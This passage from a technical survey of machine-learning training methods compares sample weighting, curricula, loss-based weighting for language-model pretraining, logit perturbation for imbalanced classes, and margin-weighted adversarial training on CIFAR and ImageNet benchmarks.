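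The result suggests that giving a mislabelled sample a small weight only delays the point at which the network memorises the wrong label. The theory covers weights with a positive lower limit, so it doesn't apply to dropping a sample, which is the surer way to stop the network from fitting it. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that a weighting model trained jointly with the classifier eventually loses its influence.

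Zhou and colleagues, in their work on a universal difficulty measure, defend hard-first weights against both papers. They measure difficulty by expected error instead of margin, and derive bounds in which high weights on hard samples speed up training and improve accuracy on new data. Moturu and colleagues object that both this theory and that of Xu and colleagues assume no noise in the training data. This matters because expected error is also high for mislabelled samples, so the recommended weights would be largest on samples where large weights do harm.

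### Does the order matter?

Curriculum learning weights samples on a schedule that starts the hardest ones at 0 and brings every sample to 1 by the end. Wu and colleagues tested it with over 25,000 models. They ranked samples by the c-score and tried 180 schedules, which differed in how many samples the network started with and how fast the rest were added. For each schedule, they compared easiest-first, hardest-first and random orders.

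No order of samples gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 when a ResNet-50 was trained for 35,200 steps, about 100 epochs. A random order did as well as the others, so any small benefit came from the growing size of the dataset and not from difficulty. The baseline was stricter than most. The best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, so the baseline was also the best of 180 averages, each over the results of three ordinarily trained networks (540 in total). Many published gains from curricula might disappear against such a baseline.

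The easiest-first order became useful when training lasted only 1,760 or 352 steps (about five epochs or one), or when some labels were wrong. The hardest-first order helped in neither case. The benefit in short training fits the theory that weights mainly affect the speed of learning, and the benefit with wrong labels fits the tradition of starting with easy samples when the data is noisy. The experiments fixed the ranking before training began, so they don't show whether weights that follow the current loss would do better.

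### Weighting texts during pretraining

A language model that reads each text once doesn't fit all its data, so Byrd and Lipton's objection has much less force in pretraining. Sow and colleagues tested three weighting rules that use only the losses in the current batch. They rescale each loss to a value h between −1 and 1, compute a raw score from h, and pass the scores through a softmax to get weights that add up to 1. The rules differ in the raw score:

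- LinUpper uses h + 1, capped at 1, so the weight rises with the loss up to the middle of the range and then stays level.
- Quadratic uses 1 − h², which favours medium losses.
- Extremes uses the absolute value of h, which favours both ends.

If A to D were four texts with the losses in the earlier table, then at a softmax temperature of 1, LinUpper would give them 0.60, 0.86, 0.92 and 1.63 times the uniform weight. The temperature starts high, which makes the weights nearly equal at first, and falls during training.

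The table gives results for a model with about 300 million parameters. The loss is the average over held-out text from seven domains, and accuracy is the average over four reasoning tasks.

| Rule | Held-out loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 3.13 | 39.4% |
| LinUpper | 3.10 | 40.9% |
| Quadratic | 3.19 | 39.3% |
| Extremes | 3.21 | 39.8% |

Sow and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving less weight to low-loss texts, many of them repetitive. However, the loss on computer code rose from 1.66 to 1.72. In larger experiments, LinUpper raised average performance on 19 tasks from 46.56% to 47.55% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens, and from 49.79% to 51.14% for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 175 billion tokens. The smaller model improved on 11 of the tasks and the larger on 14. These gains are modest,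 but the method adds almost no computation.

The supporting theorem assumes that each loss is convex and that one set of model parameters minimises all the losses at once, neither of which holds for a language model. Under the theorem, a text's weight should grow with the gap between its current loss and its lowest achievable loss, which is much closer to the reducible holdout loss than to the loss itself. A page of serial numbers, for example, has a high loss but almost no gap. LinUpper caps the weight such texts can get, and this may matter as much as the low weight it gives easy texts.

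*DomainPilot* (2026) questions whether the loss of a single text is the right signal, arguing that it mixes up at least four things: novelty, noise, the difficulty of the domain and the instability of short texts. It notes that DataFlex responds by switching weighting off until the model has partly adapted, which helps but leaves the signal just as ambiguous. Descriptions of which samples a method emphasises are also inconsistent. DataFlex cites a 2024 paper on continued training as evidence for emphasising hard samples, while Sow, one of that paper's co-authors, describes the method as focusing on medium losses.

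Another approach is to weight whole domains, such as web pages or mathematics. Wu groups the methods for choosing these weights by whether they run small experiments, fit a formula relating weights to performance, or solve an optimisation problem. DoReMi, an influential method, gives more weight to domains where a small model's loss is much higher than a reference model's. According to *DomainPilot*, DoReMi triples the total computation and has only been shown to work at 30 billion tokens.

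*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does the opposite of LinUpper and gives more weight to low-loss domains. Its method, LARE, weights each domain by one over the square root of its running average loss, so a domain with a loss of 1 gets twice the weight of a domain with a loss of 4. The test used 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. LARE's weights stayed close to the fixed ratios of 1:2 and 1:3, and the final result was competitive with a fixed 1:2, which normally takes a series of trial runs to find.

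The two results needn't conflict. A domain can have a high average loss because its text is inherently less predictable, and reducing its weight stops it from dominating the updates. Within a batch, a low loss more often means the model has already learned the text. An easy-first rule between domains could therefore work alongside a hard-first rule within them, but neither paper tests this combination.

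### Evolved sampling

When a model sees its data more than once, as in fine-tuning and image classification, the loss history becomes available again. Cheng and colleagues use it to decide which samples in a large batch deserve a backward pass. They keep a running average s of each sample's loss and compute the sampling weight from the average and the latest loss:

w = 0.2 · s_old + 0.8 · latest loss

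s_new = 0.9 · s_old + 0.1 · latest loss

Cheng and colleagues explain that a steadily falling loss lowers a sample's weight, but this is true only relative to the sample's running average, s. If two samples both have a loss of 0.9 now, but one has s = 2.0 and the other has s = 0.5, the default constants give them weights of 1.12 and 0.82. The sample whose loss has fallen is therefore still more likely to be chosen. The formula is best understood as the current loss with some of its noise smoothed out.

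At each step the method computes the losses of a large batch and draws a quarter of its samples for the update, with probabilities proportional to w. It doesn't correct for the unequal probabilities, so it is a hard-first rule. An extended version also randomly prunes 20% of the dataset each epoch, with higher-weight samples more likely to stay. The table shows accuracy and the reduction in total training time.

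| Task | All samples | Evolved sampling | With pruning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 95.4%, 10% less time | 95.3%, 24% less time |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8% | 78.8%, 10% less time | 78.6%, 24% less time |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning a large vision model | 84.4% | 84.7%, 26% less time | 85.0%, 41% less time |
| GLUE, eight language tasks | 83.4% | 83.9%, 20% less time | 83.6%, 33% less time |

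Skipping three quarters of the backward passes saves much less than three quarters of the time, because every sample still needs a forward pass. If a forward pass takes a third of the computation of a full training step, the most we could expect to save is about 40%, and small networks save much less. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems, using a single GPU that could hold only eight samples in memory at a time. With pruning, the model trained faster and scored better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

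Sampling by the current loss alone was less accurate, with 84.3% on ImageNet and 82.6% on GLUE. It saved about as much time on GLUE (21%) and more on ImageNet (36%). The smoothing therefore seems to help accuracy but slow training somewhat. However, the differences in accuracy are mostly below one point, on averages of three or four runs. Accuracy fell when the method kept only one sample in 32 or fewer, because the updates became too noisy.

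## Perturbing the logits or inputs of individual samples

Perturbation changes the numbers that go into a sample's loss, whereas weighting changes how much the sample counts. Wu and Yao list perturbation as one of five main ways to optimise training data, alongside resampling, augmentation, weighting and pruning. Perturbing the logits takes almost no extra computation, while perturbing the input can take ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

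A logit perturbation is a vector δ that training adds to a sample's logits u before the softmax:

perturbed loss = −ln softmax(u + δ)_y

At test time the network uses its unperturbed logits. Sample B has logits (2.197, 2.303, 0) and a loss of 0.799. Adding δ = (−1, 0, 0) changes the exponentials to 3.31, 10 and 1, so p_y falls from 0.45 to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.464. To bring the loss back to 0.799, the network has to increase the logit margin by 1 by raising the labelled class's logit relative to the others. With δ = (1, 0, 0), the loss falls to 0.371, and the network can reach a loss of 0.799 with one unit less margin.

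Perturbing only the label's logit changes the length of the logit gradient but not its direction, because the other classes keep the same shares of their total probability. The perturbation therefore acts as a weight that depends on the network's output. With δ = (−1, 0, 0), this weight is 2.32 for A, 1.40 for B, 1.34 for C and 1.01 for D. D's gradient is already close to its maximum length, so the extra margin hardly affects it. For very confident correct predictions, the weight approaches e (2.72).

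### Perturbations set by class size

The best-known perturbations aim to help rare classes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, subtract a margin from the label's logit that depends on the number n_y of training samples in its class:

Δ_y = C / n_y^(1/4)

The exponent comes from an upper bound on test error. For two classes whose training samples the network classifies correctly, the bound on the average error per class grows with 1/(γ_1 √n_1) + 1/(γ_2 √n_2), where γ_j is the smallest margin in class j. Shifting the decision boundary increases one class's margin and reduces the other's by the same amount, so the bound is lowest when each γ_j is proportional to n_j^(−1/4). On ImageNet-LT, where the largest class is 256 times the size of the smallest, the smallest class gets four times the margin of the largest.

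The exponent isn't firmly established. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound may hold for large networks, which would give an exponent of −1/3 and raise the ratio to 6.3. They derive the rule for two classes and simply extend it to many. They scale the feature vector and the class weights to length 1 to give the margin a fixed unit. They combine the loss with deferred weighting, which gives rare classes more weight only after the learning rate has dropped, because weighting from the start produced worse features.

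Logit adjustment, which Menon and co-workers introduced, adds δ_j = λ ln π_j to each logit, where π_j is class j's share of the training set. With λ = 1, this multiplies each class's exponential by its share. If the three classes have shares of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, B's exponentials of 9, 10 and 1 become 0.45, 5 and 0.45, and its loss rises from 0.799 to 2.57. If B's class instead has a share of 0.50 and its strongest rival 0.05, the loss falls from 0.799 to 0.19.

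*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains the rule with Bayes' theorem. A normally trained network learns probabilities proportional to P(x | y) · π_y, so it favours common classes even when the image fits a rare one equally well. Subtracting ln π_y from its logits after training removes that factor. Adding ln π_y during training serves the same purpose, because the perturbation then accounts for class frequency and the unperturbed logits don't have to. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes the method as Fisher consistent for the average error per class, meaning that with unlimited data it produces the classifier that minimises this error. It adds that such methods tend to fail when the class frequencies are unknown.

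*Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) argues that a fixed margin on the label's logit packs each class more tightly but doesn't enlarge the region a rare class occupies in feature space. It instead uses random Gaussian perturbations whose size differs between classes.

### Adding the difficulty of the sample

An adjustment based only on class size is the same for every sample in a class, and rare classes can be easy to learn. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply a difficulty factor, (1 − cos θ_y)/2, by a quantity factor, 1 / ln(n_y / n_min + 1), where n_y is the size of the sample's class and n_min is the size of the smallest class. They subtract the product from cos θ_y and then multiply all the cosines by 30.

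Class size still has the larger effect on the margin. On ImageNet-LT, the quantity factor is 1.44 for the smallest class and 0.18 for the largest. A sample in the smallest class with a cosine of 0.6 gets a margin of 0.29, while the hardest possible sample in the largest class gets only 0.18.

Zhao and colleagues also tested each factor alone, which few perturbation papers do. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-LT for classes with many images (over 100), a medium number, and few (up to 20).

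| Subtracted from the label's logit | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Label-distribution-aware margin | 62.9 | 47.5 | 31.9 | 51.3 |
| Quantity factor | 61.4 | 47.7 | 33.0 | 51.0 |
| Difficulty factor | 64.7 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 51.5 |
| Difficulty × quantity | 64.1 | 49.9 | 34.7 | 53.3 |

Difficulty alone does as well overall as class size alone and lowers accuracy on the common classes less. Surprisingly, it also raises accuracy on the rarest classes from 7.7% to 28.6%, though it contains no information about class size. Deferred weighting probably explains this. The second row has exactly the figures that the paper's main results give for the label-distribution-aware margin with deferred weighting, and Zhao and colleagues use the same training strategies throughout, so the difficulty row probably includes late class weights too. The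 paper doesn't report results for those weights without a margin. The last three rows are safer to compare, and there the combination gains about two points over either factor.

### Raising the loss for some classes and lowering it for others

Li, Su and colleagues (*Class-Level Logit Perturbation*, 2022) compare existing methods by which classes' losses they raise or lower. Logit adjustment raises the loss of tail classes and lowers that of head classes. The label-distribution-aware margin raises every class's loss, most of all in the tail. Implicit semantic data augmentation, which mimics training on infinitely many random variations of each sample's features, also raises every class's loss. It had the highest error of the methods they compared on CIFAR-100 at 100:1 imbalance. They conclude that raising a class's loss during training improves its performance relative to the other classes,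 and that lowering it has the opposite effect. They prove versions of this for a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes.

Their own method, logit perturbation loss, gives each class one δ of limited length, shared by all its samples. For classes that need help, δ is the vector that raises the loss most, and for the others it is the one that lowers the loss most. On balanced data, a class needs help if its average p_y is below the mean over classes. On long-tailed data, the choice depends on the class's rank by size.

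Finding δ is simple because the derivative of the loss with respect to δ is the logit gradient, p − t. The method averages this gradient over the class's samples in the batch and takes small steps along or against it. If B were the only sample of its class in the batch, one full step along the gradient would add (−0.55, 0.50, 0.05) to its logits and raise its loss to 1.477. This loss is slightly higher than with δ = (−1, 0, 0), even though the added vector is only three quarters as long.

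On CIFAR-10 with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, the error was 22.05%, compared with 22.33% for logit adjustment. The gain is larger when the imbalance is milder. On CIFAR-100 at 10:1, the error was 39.03%, compared with 41.66% for logit adjustment. Li and colleagues expected this, because logit adjustment does less as the classes become more equal in size and nothing when they are balanced. Applying both perturbations lowered the error on CIFAR-10 at 100:1 to 21.46%.

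*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) extends perturbation to the activations of any hidden layer, where the perturbation vector has many more dimensions. *Gradient Perturbation* (2026) adds a class-level vector to the logit gradient instead of the logits and backpropagates the sum as usual. Samples in a class share the vector, but their weight updates differ because each sample's logits depend differently on the weights.

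Perturbing the gradient allows updates that perturbing the logits can't produce. With perturbed logits, the gradient always pushes the label's logit up, however large δ is, and this push shrinks as the sample's margin grows. A vector added to the gradient can push the label's logit down, and its effect shrinks only if the vector does.

### Learning the perturbation from ten characteristics

All these rules depend on one or two quantities that their designers chose. The causal logit perturbation method of Zhou and colleagues, from 2025, instead learns a separate δ for each sample from the ten training characteristics listed in the first section. Each training step works as follows:

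1. The classifier processes a batch, and the algorithm computes the ten characteristics of each sample.
2. A two-layer perturbation network turns the ten numbers into a vector δ with one entry per class.
3. The classifier takes a trial step on the loss with perturbed logits.
4. The perturbation network changes its weights to lower the trial classifier's loss on a batch from a small clean set.
5. The classifier takes the real step, using new perturbations from the updated network.

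This is the same cycle as in Meta-Weight-Net, with a vector in place of a weight. On long-tailed data, the clean set has ten images per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10.

The "causal" part concerns the clean set. Networks often rely on backgrounds, so they may misclassify a dog in water as a duck if most dogs in the training set stand on grass. To counter this, Zhou and colleagues add altered copies of the clean images. Some copies keep the background but replace the object with filler such as grey or shuffled pixels. These are labelled "not y" and have the loss −ln(1 − p_y). Other copies keep the object and its label but change the background. Zhou and colleagues also penalize the network when p_y depends on background pixels.

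The table gives test errors for a small network, ResNet-32, as Zhou and colleagues report them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 100:1 | CIFAR-10, 10:1 | CIFAR-100, 100:1 | CIFAR-100, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment | 22.33% | 11.07% | 56.11% | 41.66% |
| Logit perturbation loss | 22.05% | 10.59% | 55.75% | 39.03% |
| Adaptive logit adjustment | 21.97% | 10.64% | 54.56% | 39.42% |
| Ten characteristics, unaltered clean set | 21.86% | 10.24% | 54.23% | 38.79% |
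| Ten characteristics, altered clean set | 18.03% | 9.08% | 51.66% | 36.31% |

On CIFAR-10 at 100:1, the full method beats the best hand-set perturbation by 3.94 points, but 3.83 of those points appear only with the altered images. In the other three columns, the version with unaltered images achieves between 9% and 23% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from the scores. The rest may not either, because the perturbation network learns from clean, balanced images that the hand-set rules don't use. Context Shift Augmentation, an augmentation method with no perturbation network, had lower errors than the version with unaltered images in all four columns.

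The baselines also need checking, since papers copy them from one another. For the label-distribution-aware margin with deferred weighting on CIFAR-10 at 100:1 imbalance, Li and colleagues list an error of 25.88% and Zhou and colleagues 21.88%, though their other three figures for the method agree. One of the two is probably a typo. If 21.88% is right, this 2019 method matches one that uses ten characteristics and a learned perturbation.

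The evidence for the scores is stronger on noisy labels. With 40% flip noise on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 58.64% for Meta-Weight-Net, 61.86% for the ten characteristics with unaltered clean images and 62.93% for the full method. Most of the gain over Meta-Weight-Net came without altering the images. But Meta-Weight-Net takes one input instead of ten and also produces a weight instead of a vector, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra characteristics. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the ten characteristics improved on Meta-Weight-Net by only 0.31 points.

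Nothing in the paper shows which characteristics matter. Its leave-one-out tests never try a characteristic alone, or a perturbation network without any of them.

The printed formulas also have a weakness similar to LiLAW's. The clean-set loss in step 4 includes the perturbation, so the perturbation network can lower that loss by raising the label's logit on clean images, without improving the classifier. It can do this because the class proportion and class-weight norm largely identify the label's class.

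### Adversarial and anti-adversarial inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that raises the loss as much as possible. For photographs, each pixel can usually change by at most 8/255 of the pixel range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the perturbation by taking small steps that raise the loss and clipping any pixel's change that exceeds the limit. Adversarial training uses the altered inputs to make a network harder to fool. With ten PGD steps, it needs ten extra forward and backward passes for each update. An anti-adversarial perturbation lowers the loss as much as possible, using steps in the opposite direction.

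If altered pixels lower B's label logit by 1 relative to the other logits, the loss is 1.464, just as with the logit perturbation. But the network can respond to a perturbed input either by increasing the sample's margin or by becoming less sensitive to those pixels.

In a 2023 paper on combining the two directions, Zhou and colleagues argue that not every sample should be perturbed adversarially. Their theory uses two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier. In a one-dimensional example, the rare class has mean 2, the common class has mean −2, both have standard deviation 1, and the common class is ten times as large. Perturbing a class moves its points towards or away from the other class. The classifier then uses the best boundary for the moved points, but its errors are measured on unperturbed data.

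| Perturbation | Boundary | Error, rare class | Error, common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Both classes 0.2 towards each other | 0.64 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Rare class 0.6 towards, common class 0.2 towards | 0.52 | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Rare class 0.6 towards, common class 0.2 away | 0.24 | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Adversarial perturbations with the same bound for both classes increase errors on the rare class, which Zhou and colleagues also prove in general. A larger bound for the rare class helps a little, and adding an anti-adversarial perturbation of the common class helps much more. But errors on the common class increase, and so do total errors when the common class is ten times as large as the rare one.

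The same reasoning applies to a class that is hard because its points are more spread out. The direction reverses for mislabelled samples. Zhou and colleagues prove that adversarial versions of these samples do harm, and that larger anti-adversarial perturbations lower the error of the class that contains the wrong labels. However, this part of the theory assumes that we know which samples are mislabelled.

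In practice, a small network has to infer that from six of the ten characteristics. It outputs two weights that sum to 1, one for the adversarial loss and one for the anti-adversarial loss, and it learns from 300 clean images per class. One version of the method also sets the size of each sample's perturbation from the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Mislabelled and tail samples both tend to have large gradients and so get large perturbations, and the small network has to determine the right direction for each.

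The method seems to choose perturbations sensibly. With 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, most mislabelled samples got mainly anti-adversarial perturbations, and on clean data the hard classes got more adversarial perturbations than the easy classes. The reported errors are also far lower than those of earlier methods. Natural error is the error on unaltered images, and robust error is the error under a PGD attack.

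| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, same bound for all | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| TRADES, which also penalises changes in the output | 19.6% | 49.3% |
| Mixed directions, gradient-based bounds | 14.6% | 28.6% |

The paper's ablation varies directions and bounds but not the six characteristics. Mixing the directions alone cuts the robust error from 57.6% to 28.7%, and using different bounds for different samples barely lowers it further.

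The mixed method's robust error of 28.6% is hard to accept on this evidence. In tests by Holtz and colleagues with nearly the same pixel limit and a much larger network, the best of eight methods had a robust error of 42.6% against PGD. The mixed method's error is also almost unchanged, at 28.5%, when 20% of the training labels are wrong. A network can do well against PGD because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack, and the paper reports no stronger test. This effect can be large, as it is with margin-based weighting.

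### Adversarial training weighted by margin

Adversarial training can also use the margin to decide how much each sample counts. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, estimates a sample's distance to the decision boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction. With at most K steps, the weight is

(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

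With λ = 0 and K = 10, a sample that PGD flips in three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that it flips in seven has a weight of 0.02. Two later methods use the softmax margin m instead of the number of steps. WMMR sets the weight to exp(−αm), which with α = 1 gives 0.43 for A, 1.05 for B, 0.90 for C and 2.59 for D. MAIL uses a sigmoid function of the margin, which also decreases as the margin grows.

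Other methods set the size of the perturbation by margin, with smaller perturbations for samples near the boundary. This is compatible with giving those samples more weight. The extra weight concentrates training on samples that an attack can easily flip, and the smaller perturbation avoids training on altered images that the network has no realistic chance of classifying correctly.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that GAIRAT's robustness fails under a logit scaling attack, which multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax while PGD searches for a perturbation. The scaling doesn't change any predictions, but a larger constant concentrates the gradient that PGD follows on the wrong class with the largest logit.

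Holtz and colleagues' figures support the objection. The table shows the accuracy they measured for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 20 steps and against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 84.7% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
| MAIL | 83.2% | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| Learned weights | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
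| TRADES | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| TRADES with learned weights | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, GAIRAT is 4.8 points better against PGD but 4.6 points worse against AutoAttack. Holtz and colleagues attribute this to the distance estimate κ, which depends heavily on the path PGD takes.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) confirms that accuracy tends to fall for both GAIRAT and MAIL as the logit scaling constant rises. It still singles out important samples, but gives them a different loss function instead of a larger weight. It also notes that AutoAttack lowers accuracy further than logit scaling does, which makes AutoAttack the better test.

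Holtz and colleagues instead train a network to set the weights. Its input is the whole vector of differences between p_y and each other class's probability, because an attack often changes the prediction to a class other than the runner-up. The network learns from the robust loss on 1,000 held-out images, using the same trial-step method as Meta-Weight-Net. Models trained with these weights ("learned weights" in the table) are much more robust to AutoAttack than models trained with GAIRAT's.

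The remaining gains are modest. Learned weights raise AutoAttack accuracy by 3.4 points over ordinary adversarial training and by 1.5 points over TRADES. Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the gain over TRADES could be chance. On CIFAR-100, that gain is only 0.3 points (27.2% versus 26.9%). GAIRAT's weights combined with TRADES had the highest PGD accuracy there, 32.7%, but only 23.4% against AutoAttack.
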